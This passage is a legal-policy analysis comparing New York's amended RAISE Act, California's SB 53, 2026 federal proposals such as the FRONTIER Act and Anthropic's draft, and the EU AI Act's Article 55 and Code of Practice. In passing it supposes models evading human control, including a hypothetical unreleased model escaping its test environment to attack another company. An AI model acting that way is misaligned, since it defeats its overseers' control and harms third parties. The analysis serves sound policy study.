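Governor Kathy Hochul objected in her approval message that the bill would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (quoted in the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). To remedy this, she proposed having developers publish frameworks "with standardized criteria" (quoted in Berman and Oberfield, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI*, 2025).

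By custom, New York legislators wait for the governor to ask for a bill before sending it, and the governor can make changes a condition of signing. Legislators then pass the changes as a separate bill, known as chapter amendments, according to MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation. Hochul waited until December. City & State (2025), a New York political magazine, reported that she opened negotiations with a text almost identical to SB 53, and said that pressure from wealthy AI companies had led to earlier changes in the California bill. Legislators secured a few stronger terms, and Hochul signed the Act that month and the amendments on 27 March 2026.

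The amendments repealed the entire June text, including the ban on deployment. The New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and follow a framework on the same ten matters as in California.

| | SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | SB 53, signed 2025 | RAISE Act as amended, March 2026 |
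|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on releasing a model | No unreasonable risk of critical harm | No unreasonable risk of critical harm | None, beyond the developer's own framework | None, beyond the developer's own framework |
| Who specifies the safeguards | Developer, auditor, state guidance, court | Developer, then court | Developer | Developer |
| Maximum penalty on a developer | 10%, then 30%, of the cost of computing power | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
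| Fine possible before harm | Only for an imminent threat | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Hochul's complaint had some merit, because a company could not have looked up which risks were unreasonable. But legislators had less drastic options than repeal. They could have listed the factors for a court to consider, as California's legislators had, or kept the ban and told a regulator to define unreasonable risk before any fines began. The amendments instead created a regulator with power to write rules, but repealed the duty that those rules could have made specific.

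The framework's "standardized criteria" require every developer to address the same ten matters, so readers can compare the frameworks, but neither state defines a good answer on any of them. Two developers could set very different thresholds for a dangerous capability and both comply.

The bill's backers nevertheless accepted the change. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* warned that time to address severe AI risks might soon run out. That was a reason to take a weaker law immediately, especially since the alternative was probably a veto.

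### Developers writing their own duty

Under both laws, each developer specifies its own duty before any harm occurs. This has advantages over a general duty of care. A company can hardly complain that it lacked fair notice of a promise it wrote, and it can revise its framework as its models change. It is also easier for a court to enforce a specific promise than to decide what a careful developer would have done.

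A company can decide how much to promise. If one developer promises to let outside evaluators test every new model for four weeks, then releases a model after three weeks, it has broken its framework and can be liable for up to $1 million. If a rival promises "appropriate" external testing and allows three days, the attorney general would have to persuade a court that three days was inappropriate, which is as hard as proving a lack of reasonable care. The more careful developer runs the greater legal risk, so its lawyers have a reason to recommend vaguer wording.

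SB 1047 dealt with part of this problem by requiring protocols to be objective and detailed enough for a third party to check. SB 53 has no such provision. The New York law requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle the ten matters, which gives the state a better argument against an empty framework.

A developer can also change its promises, but both laws require it to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. It can therefore drop an inconvenient safeguard and explain why afterwards, as long as it changes the promise before breaking it. Having to explain publicly may deter some companies, particularly if reporters and rivals read the explanations closely. Neither state's officials can reject a change, whereas the British regulator can reject an offshore platform's safety case.

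The fines are unlikely to add much pressure. For the smallest company that counts as large, a $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. Several violations would cost more, but saving a few weeks before a major release could easily be worth one fine. The prospect of a public lawsuit, and of explaining the breach to customers and investors, may matter more than the money.

Both laws leave existing legal duties in place, so an injured person can still sue for negligence. Neither law gives developers a safe harbour for following a framework.

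### What New York's regulator can add

New York has given one institution more power to influence what frameworks contain than any institution in California has. The amended Act sets up an office within the state's Department of Financial Services, which already regulates the cybersecurity of banks and insurers. Large frontier developers each pay a proportional share of the office's costs. They must send it summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report serious safety incidents to the office within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

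The Act also bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts. The requirement resembles a licence, but the office has no duty to judge whether the company's models are safe. A company that fails to file can be fined $1,000 a day.

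The office may adopt regulations to implement the Act "as needed", and may consider requiring further reports or publications. DWT contrasts this with California, where the agency responsible for SB 53 has no broad rulemaking power, and suggests that the New York department may seek the leading role in AI that it has had in cybersecurity. The office could, for example, specify how precisely a developer must state the capability level at which it will add safeguards, which would make frameworks easier to enforce and compare.

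The office probably could not go further and prescribe the safeguards themselves. Its rules must implement the Act, which since March has contained no general duty to keep risk at a reasonable level. If the office required a particular security measure, or forbade the release of models above some level of danger, opponents could object that it was restoring a duty legislators had repealed. The federal government may also challenge the Act, because President Trump has directed agencies to contest state AI laws they consider too burdensome.

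Starting in January 2028, the office must report each year to the governor and legislative leaders, and it may recommend changes to the Act. By then it should have received a year of incident reports and risk summaries, which legislators did not have when they debated what counted as an unreasonable risk.

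## Federal proposals of 2026 and who would decide under each

By early December 2026 Congress had passed no law on frontier AI, although its members and one AI company had put forward at least half a dozen competing plans. Most would make large developers publish safety frameworks and report incidents, as California and New York do. The plans differ most over who may declare a model too dangerous to release and who can overrule that decision.

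### The Senate talks on a duty of care

In September 2026 three senators were negotiating a bill that would revive the kind of duty California and New York had dropped. They were John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, the senior Democrat in the talks. They had published no text, so the reported terms come from aides and lobbyists. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that developers would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. A day later, Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported that the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and could send government auditors to test their products. Reuters could not establish what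 would count as "reasonable".

These two versions would impose different duties on a developer. A company can design a model with the goal of preventing a catastrophe and still do it badly, whereas a duty to take reasonable steps lets someone else judge whether the company did enough. Making the developer supply the proof would also shift the burden to it, much as the British Act of 1974 makes an accused employer show that it could not reasonably have done more.

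The commerce secretary would judge the proof first. After *Loper Bright*, courts would give that judgment much weight only if Congress also let the secretary define reasonable steps by regulation. According to Reuters, the negotiators were also discussing a role for federal courts when the government wanted to block a release, and companies could challenge a block there.

*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) quoted sources who thought this was the only bill with a chance of passing before 2027. But President Trump said existing powers were adequate, and senators left for the election recess without advancing a comprehensive AI package, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology.

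### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in July. Any company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish a report on each new one. A company that had also spent at least $1 billion on AI and taken in more than $50 million over three years would have to follow a published framework and hire an auditor every year to check that it did. Officials could raise these thresholds but not lower them, so a dangerous model trained with less computing power would stay outside the bill until Congress amended it.

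Only the largest developers, with more than $5 billion of revenue and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years, would be judged on whether their safeguards were good enough. Each would hire an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the Commerce Department, to assess whether the developer had reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", meaning that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

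This test resembles the Hand formula but is more lenient. Suppose a model would bring the public $10 billion of benefits in a year and has a 1-in-500 chance of helping someone release a pathogen that kills 100,000 people. If each death counts as a loss of $10 million, the expected harm is $2 billion and the model passes. Suppose also that better filters would cost $300 million and halve the risk, preventing $1 billion of expected harm. Leaving them out would be negligent under the Hand formula, but the model passes this test without them. The test therefore lets developers of more useful models leave more avoidable danger in place.

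The verifiers would propose their own benchmarks and methods, and a new under secretary of commerce would license only those whose plans were adequate. Defending the June draft from which the bill grew, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) called private organisations "inherently more agile than a federal regulator". Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article on that draft, gives a better reason: the necessary tests do not exist yet, so a government laboratory could not run them. Several verifiers might invent better tests than a single agency would.

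Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, doubts that testing is enough. Outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", she said, as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). A paper she co-wrote also warns of industry capture. The bill partly addresses this by requiring verifiers to show that they are independent of the industry, but each would get its income from a handful of developers. People hurt in a catastrophe could sue a verifier only for wilful misconduct, so a careless verifier would mainly risk losing its licence.

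Bogen's first criticism fits the July text closely. A verifier would report to the developer and the Commerce Department at least every six months and recommend corrections. The developer would have 14 days to describe its response, and the verifier another seven to give an opinion on it. A company that failed to respond could owe up to $1 million a day, but the bill does not expressly require it to adopt the corrections or reach the acceptable level. The under secretary's rules must cover "circumstances mandating corrective action", but that phrase appears in a list about licensing verifiers, and it is unclear whether such rules could bind developers.

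Revisions that Trahan outlined on 19 November would fill much of this gap by letting officials order specific corrections. They would also add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). By the end of the month, Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and Trahan had not released the full text.

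In the July version, the government can compel a developer to change course mainly in an emergency. The commerce secretary may suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The risk must be of a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a weapon, a crime or cyberattack that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, complains that the government would therefore see a great deal but act only on very large events.

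The word "imminent" restricts the secretary less than it seems. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a catastrophic risk that is "present or impending", so the disaster itself could be years away. The secretary would mostly have to decide whether the risk was foreseeable and "material", a term the bill does not define.

### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic confirmed in October 2026 that it was circulating its own bill. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government could block a model under the bill only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion of damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Developers would hire evaluators registered with the Commerce Department,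 who would have 72 hours to report such a risk.

Anthropic's proposed bill sets a threshold close to the FRONTIER Act's, but a federal judge in the District of Columbia would decide whether to halt a model, and only at the Commerce Department's request. No other federal agency could suspend the model, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's summary. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that restriction, because in June the government had forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. The FRONTIER Act also closes off other federal routes to stopping a model on these grounds, but it leaves the first decision with the commerce secretary.

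Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other frontier developers had done, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. A company spokesperson told the news agency AFP that the draft would let the government "block or deter dangerous deployments of the most powerful models", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. Both descriptions can be true. A judge is harder for a president to pressure than a cabinet secretary and hears the company before stopping anything, but has to learn the science from the parties' experts.

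Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further on 30 November. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that his outline included compulsory risk assessments before training, government power to block models that failed independent safety tests, and perhaps a wait of 60 to 90 days before developers used a powerful new model to build its successor. Representative Greg Casar replied that Congress should ban AI too powerful for humans to control, and he and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to do so. A ban would remove the need to define careful development of such systems, but someone would still have to decide which systems it covered.

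### One release under both proposals

Suppose the developer of the model that might help someone release a pathogen plans to release the model on Monday. The developer puts the yearly chance of the disaster at 1 in 500, and the outside evaluator puts it at 1 in 50. By the evaluator's estimate, the expected harm is $20 billion, twice the benefits. The evaluator also considers the risk imminent.

Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, the dispute would go as follows:

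1. The verifier refers the matter to the commerce secretary within 72 hours.
2. The secretary gives the company notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless there is no time, and then issues a provisional order. It takes effect as soon as the company receives it.
3. The company has 10 days to ask for a hearing inside the department, which must rule within 30 days. The secretary has to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order.
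4. The secretary may then issue a final order lasting 90 days, and can renew it on a fresh finding.
5. The company can now go to the federal district court in the District of Columbia, which may overturn the order only if it is arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful.

The model could be off the market for about 40 days before a judge looked at the evidence. If the secretary let the provisional order lapse without a final one, no court would review it except on a constitutional claim. A judge who did review the case would decide whether the secretary had good enough reasons for accepting the estimate of 1 in 50, not which estimate was correct. German judges adopted a similar division of responsibility in the Wyhl reactor case.

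The order would at least have to be specific, setting out the restrictions, the conditions for lifting them and any correction that would remove the danger. It should therefore avoid the vagueness that led a court to vacate the FTC's order against LabMD. A company that defied the order could owe $10 million a day. A jury might decide whether the company had disobeyed, but the bill bars challenges to the order's validity in that suit.

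Under Anthropic's draft, the evaluator would also have 72 hours to report, but the company could release the model on Monday unless a judge had stopped it. The Commerce Department would have to persuade the judge that the evaluator's estimate was believable and that the danger was imminent. On an ordinary reading, a plot already under way would count as imminent, but a 2 per cent chance spread over the next year might not.

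If the dispute lasted 45 days, keeping the model off the market would cost the public about $1.2 billion in benefits. Leaving it on the market would cause about $2.5 billion of expected harm if the evaluator was right and $0.25 billion if the developer was right. Suspending first is worthwhile if the evaluator has at least a 44 per cent chance of being right. A judge can act on an urgent request within days, which would narrow the difference between the proposals only if the government had its evidence ready.

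### Standards, outlines and damages suits

Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, would have engineers specify the duty in advance. Under the framework she published on 7 October, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would write standards for AI systems capable of catastrophic harm. Government and independent experts would test the systems continuously, and independent auditors would check that developers met the standards before release. This is the proposal closest to a set of rules, although Cantwell has not published a bill.

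The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, liked the choice of NIST because companies usually adopt its guidance voluntarily. It feared that compulsory audits could turn the plan into an "FDA for AI", and complained that Cantwell called in her introduction for an audit before release, though she did not clearly require one in the section on auditing. But the introduction is fairly clear, and an audit would have little to enforce if companies could ignore the standards. Cato's underlying objection is to the government having any power over release. The slow licensing of nuclear plants gives that objection some force, particularly if the standards lag behind the models.

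Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer have released an outline of a SAFE AI Act. In their announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs objected that companies now "write their own rules". The sponsors promise mandatory frameworks, outside checks, civil penalties and emergency power over models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". The announcement does not name the official who would use that power or the court that would review it, and Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking advice on the text.

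Senator Marsha Blackburn's discussion draft, the Trump America AI Act of March 2026, relies mostly on courts after harm has occurred. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg's analysis, *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability, Section 230* (2026), developers would owe a duty to prevent foreseeable harm. People could sue for negligence, strict liability or breach of warranty over financial, reputational and psychological harm as well as injury. If a design was "manifestly unreasonable", the claimant would not have to prove that a reasonable alternative existed. Like Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine, this exception would make suing cheaper but give other developers less guidance.

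Blackburn's proposal would also make developers of advanced AI take part in federal evaluations or pay at least $1 million a day. If a disaster caused more damage than the developer could pay for, those evaluations would matter more than the lawsuits.

Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed a stricter regime, which Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) compares to the oversight of national banks. AI companies worth $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress, smaller ones would need a charter from a new authority, and high-risk systems would need federal approval before release. Legislators would then decide which individual companies could operate, though they have less time and expertise for this than an agency does.

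| Proposal | Triggering words | First decider | Reviewer | Before or after harm | Effect on state law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar talks | "Reasonable" steps to prevent harm | Commerce secretary | Federal court | Before | Blocks some state laws on AI risks |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | "Acceptable" mitigation; "imminent catastrophic risk" | Licensed verifier on mitigation; commerce secretary on emergency orders | D.C. federal court, for final orders | Before | Displaces state rules on frontier transparency, audits and incident reports |
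| Anthropic's draft | Foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage | D.C. federal judge, at Commerce's request | Presumably an appeal court | Before | Overrides some state laws on the same subjects |
| Cantwell's framework | NIST's standards for catastrophic risks | NIST, then auditors | Not specified | Before | Not specified |
| SAFE AI Act outline | "Serious and immediate danger" | Not named in the announcement | Not named in the announcement | Before | States may go further |
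| Blackburn's draft | Foreseeable harm; "manifestly unreasonable" design | Judge or jury | Appeal court | Mostly after | Keeps general state law; overrides some conflicting rules |

### Who decides which state laws survive

The July text of the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers about frontier transparency, audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and an Illinois law as the bill's targets. The bill preserves generally applicable laws, so people injured by a model could probably still sue for negligence, and a jury could find a developer careless even if its verifier had approved the safeguards.

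Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected to the preemption and to the lack of any route for whistleblowers to report violations. Public Knowledge, a consumer group, came to support the bill because the sponsors had narrowed the preemption since June, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Technology companies want one national standard. Matt Schruers, who heads a trade association for them, argued at a conference on 1 December that conflicting state rules fall hardest on small businesses (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). That argument is weaker here because the frontier safety laws exempt small businesses from most duties.

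Trahan's November outline would preserve state laws that are more protective than the federal one. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide which laws qualify. New York's maximum fine for a repeated violation is $3 million. The July FRONTIER text allows $1 million for each day a violation continues, so New York's fine is higher for a one-day lapse but lower for a week-long one. Unless Congress gave the decision to an agency, a judge would have to decide whether to compare the laws as a whole or provision by provision.

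Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Bills that have not passed by then will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Cantwell could return as chair of the Commerce Committee. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a presidential veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, and he sees signs of majorities that large for incident reporting, whistleblower protection and "kill switches" for dangerous models. A kill switch would raise the same disagreement over whether a cabinet secretary or a judge should decide when to use it.

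## The European Union's duty on providers of the most capable models

While Congress debates a federal duty, the European Union has had its own in force since August 2025. Its AI Act puts extra obligations on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly those capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The European Commission, the EU's executive, presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California and New York. The provider, the company that puts the model on the market, must notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue that its model is an exception.

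### What Article 55 leaves open

Article 55 of the Act requires these providers to test their models with methods "reflecting the state of the art", "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level", report serious incidents, and "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection". The wording is from *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's copy of the current text.

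The obligation to mitigate matters most and is the least specific. If a provider's filters cut the yearly chance of a disaster from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200, this mitigates the risk, but Article 55 does not say whether the provider must do more. Nor does the article mention reasonableness or cost, which American and British courts weigh. Article 56, on codes of practice, comes closest to setting a standard by saying that the measures in a code should be proportionate to the severity and probability of the risk.

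It is also unclear when the duty begins. Article 55 covers risks from a model's development, but the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. If an unreleased model broke out of a test environment and attacked another company, its developer could argue that the duty did not yet apply.

### The Code of Practice

Legislators left the details to a code of practice. The idea apparently goes back to November 2023, when the French, German and Italian governments opposed binding rules for these models and proposed codes of conduct instead. The AI Office, the European Commission's department for AI, appointed thirteen independent experts to lead the drafting. They received more than 1,600 written submissions and feedback from 40 workshops, according to the Commission.

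The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) singles out four risks: help with biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control over AI, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. A company that signs the chapter agrees to do the following:

1. It writes a safety framework and reviews it at least once a year.
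2. It works out how a model could cause each kind of harm and tests for it, normally with the help of independent evaluators.
3. It compares the results with limits that it has set in advance.
4. It adds safeguards where a risk is too high, and goes ahead only if it judges every systemic risk acceptable.
5. It sends the AI Office a report on the model before release, and afterwards reports serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm.

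In the third step, providers largely answer for themselves the question that Article 55 leaves open. The Code calls for measurable "tiers" of risk based on what a model can do, with a safety margin. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that providers decide how much risk is acceptable, but that fixing the limits in advance stops them from adjusting their tolerance just before a release.

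Suppose that one novice in twenty can complete a dangerous laboratory procedure unaided, and that three in twenty can do so with a new model's help. One provider's framework requires more safeguards if more than two in twenty succeed with a model's help, and a rival's only if more than six do. Under their own frameworks, the first provider would have to strengthen its safeguards, while the rival could release an identical model unchanged. The Code requires such limits to be "appropriate", so the AI Office could still object to the rival's limit, and the rival would have to justify it. That gives the regulator a stronger basis for objecting than California's law does, but the dispute would again depend on the meaning of a general word.

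A provider can also change its limits if it explains the change to the AI Office. The nonprofit evaluator METR (2025) wrote a template framework based on the Code, but it has placeholder sections for companies to complete, so a company that copied it would still have to make many of the decisions itself.

### Industry influence

Critics say that providers have too much control over the standard by which the Commission will judge them. Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (2026) argues that the AI Office is enforcing definitions over which it has little power. Providers decide what counts as "safe", when an evaluation is conclusive and when to stop testing, but they do not have to disclose these decisions as judgments. Lena proposes a public classification of these choices, which would make them visible without dictating them.

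AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) argues that the Code turns the statute's high-level requirements into concrete standards that will probably make companies' practices safer. This is convincing about procedure. A signatory has to test for loss of control, for example, whether or not it thinks the risk is serious. The argument is weaker on how much risk is acceptable, because the Code sets no numerical limit. The drafters may have had little choice, since no regulator had a tested figure, but a company that profits from a release has an interest in a high limit.

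Some in the industry thought the Code was too strict. Meta refused to sign, and its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

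### What signing is worth

The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate voluntary tool for showing compliance. The Commission will focus on whether signatories follow the Code, according to its *General FAQ*, and a company that opts out of a chapter loses that benefit for the matters the chapter covers. The Commission must also take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

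This falls short of a safe harbour. In the recitals of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments adopted in July, legislators wrote that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and do not create a presumption of conformity. They also removed the Commission's power to formally approve a code and give it general validity across the EU. The law firm Paul Weiss reported that the AI Office said it would treat signatories that comply with the Code as complying with the Act. That is how the Commission intends to use its own powers, and an EU court could still read Article 55 differently. However, a company fined despite following the Code could argue that it relied on the Commission's assurances, and EU law sometimes protects such reliance.

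Because Meta refused to sign the code of practice, it has to show "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. A British employer that departs from an approved code must similarly justify its own method.

| Source of detail | Who decides | Legal effect | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code of Practice | Independent experts; each provider sets its own risk limits | Provider may rely on it to show compliance | In use |
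| Commission guidelines | Commission | Not binding on the courts | Mainly explain which models and companies the rules cover |
| Harmonised standard | European standards bodies, at the Commission's request | Presumption of conformity | None yet for these models |
| Common rules | Commission, with a committee of member states | Binding | Available if the AI Office finds the Code inadequate |

### The older method: requirements and standards

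The EU has regulated the safety of machines, toys and many other products in a similar way since the 1980s, but with more exact technical detail. Legislators write "essential requirements" in general terms. European standards bodies, where industry engineers do much of the work, then write harmonised standards that explain how to meet those requirements. A manufacturer that follows a harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity, so an authority that thinks the product unsafe has to show why. The manufacturer may use another method, but then has to prove that it works.

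For example, the law on machinery requires manufacturers to protect people from moving parts. A standard on safety distances turns this duty into measurements. A guard with square openings 20 millimetres wide must stand at least 120 millimetres from the moving parts, so that a finger cannot reach them. Engineers and inspectors can both check this distance with a ruler.

The presumption does not settle every dispute. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), a builder sued the supplier of crushed rock that had swollen and cracked a youth centre in Dublin. The EU Court of Justice held that it can interpret harmonised standards because they are part of EU law. But it held that the presumption did not bind the Irish judges when they decided whether the rock was fit for purpose under the contract.

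Under Article 55, providers may rely on the Code only until a harmonised standard is published. Following that standard would give them the stronger presumption, as far as the standard covers the obligation. Nobody has yet produced a figure like the 120 millimetres for machinery that would apply to an AI model that might help someone make a weapon. Engineers have measured fingers and studied machine accidents for generations, but the methods for testing dangerous AI capabilities are a few years old and change with each generation of models.

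Standards are also late for simpler AI systems. The Omnibus postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as recruitment, from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to August 2028, partly because the standards were not ready. The Commission had wanted the start date to depend on its own finding that standards and other tools were available, but the member states and the European Parliament preferred fixed dates, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Fixed dates prevent a standards body, or the companies represented on it, from delaying the law indefinitely. But if the standards are late again, firms will have to meet the duty without them.

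### Enforcement since August 2026

The Omnibus did not postpone Article 55. Providers have owed the duty since 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, as planned. The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself or through independent experts, and require a provider to reduce a risk. In serious cases it can restrict the model or take it off the market. Under Article 101, it can also fine a provider that breaks the rules "intentionally or negligently" up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

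The 3% limit exceeds the fixed €15 million limit once turnover passes €500 million. A company with €20 billion of turnover could be fined up to €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. The Commission can impose a fine before anyone is injured. But to find that a provider acted "negligently", it has to decide what a careful provider would have done, and it has to do so before a court considers the question.

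The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. Some requests concerned security, outside evaluations and monitoring models after release, and reportedly went to developers of some of the most advanced models. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. In November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. By early December the Commission had not announced a fine under Article 101, so companies still had no decision showing how much mitigation it considers enough.

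The AI Office unit that evaluates models has only 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Omnibus requires the EU to give the AI Office adequate resources, but only subject to the normal budget process. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit, told Soares that regulators should focus on the few providers with the most capable models, and that the first three to six months would set the tone for years. With so few staff, focusing on those providers is probably the only practical approach.

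### Review by judges

A provider can challenge the Commission's decisions before the EU's courts in Luxembourg, which have no juries. The judges have "unlimited jurisdiction" over fines, so they may cancel, reduce or increase them. They can annul an order to add safeguards or withdraw a model, but they cannot replace it with their own. When a decision depends on complex technical assessments, EU judges normally check that the evidence is accurate and complete and supports the conclusion, without making their own assessment. The German courts took a similar approach to nuclear licences.

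The judges decide what Article 55 means, and their reading would apply throughout the EU. If they held that "mitigate" requires every measure whose cost is not grossly disproportionate to its benefit, or only measures worth their cost, every provider would know which test applied. Other providers would learn less from a ruling that one company's filters were inadequate.

Such guidance could take a long time to arrive. The Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion in 2009 for abusing its dominance in computer chips, and the litigation over that fine ended in 2024, when Intel won. Competition cases are unusually slow, but even a case a third as long would span many generations of AI models.

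### What injured people can claim

People harmed by an AI model can seek compensation under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, since Article 55 does not itself provide for it. The Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. The injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. Recognised psychological injury now counts as damage. According to Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), a product is generally defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. After the harm has occurred, national judges decide whether the product met that standard.

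Parents whose child died after talking to a chatbot would therefore not need to show what a careful developer would have done. A judge would still have to decide how safe the public may expect a chatbot to be, which is another open standard. The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) notes that judges can order a company to disclose evidence and presume a defect if it refuses. This helps claimants who could never reconstruct a model's training themselves.

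Judges also presume a defect if the claimant shows that the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage, as Mondaq's *The New Product Liability Directive* explains. The rule resembles negligence per se in the United States, and is likewise hard to use when the requirement is vague. It is not settled whether Article 55 counts as such a requirement. Even if judges accept that it does, a claimant would have to prove that the provider had mitigated too little. A Commission decision against that provider could supply much of the proof. A breach of the Code alone would not trigger the presumption, because the Code is voluntary.

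The Directive leaves out many of the losses that a frontier model might cause. Only individuals can claim, and not for property that they use exclusively for work. A company could not use the Directive to recover millions of euros spent repairing its network after an AI agent broke in. In most countries a provider can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, a defence that suits providers of new technology.

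National laws may not match when the Directive starts to apply. By June 2026 only Hungary had passed its legislation, according to Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*. It also found differences between other countries' drafts, although the Directive generally forbids such differences. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported on 4 December that Ireland had not published a draft. Claimants cannot normally enforce a directive against a private company until their country has put it into national law, though judges must interpret existing law to fit the directive as far as they can.

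In 2022 the Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove fault and causation in claims outside product liability. It withdrew the proposal in the second half of 2025 during a drive to reduce regulation, according to *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026). Companies harmed by a model therefore depend on national law, such as the general rules on fault in the French and German civil codes. German law also makes people liable for breaking a statute that protects others, so judges there may have to decide whether Article 55 is such a statute. The highest courts of the two countries could reach different conclusions about the same model.
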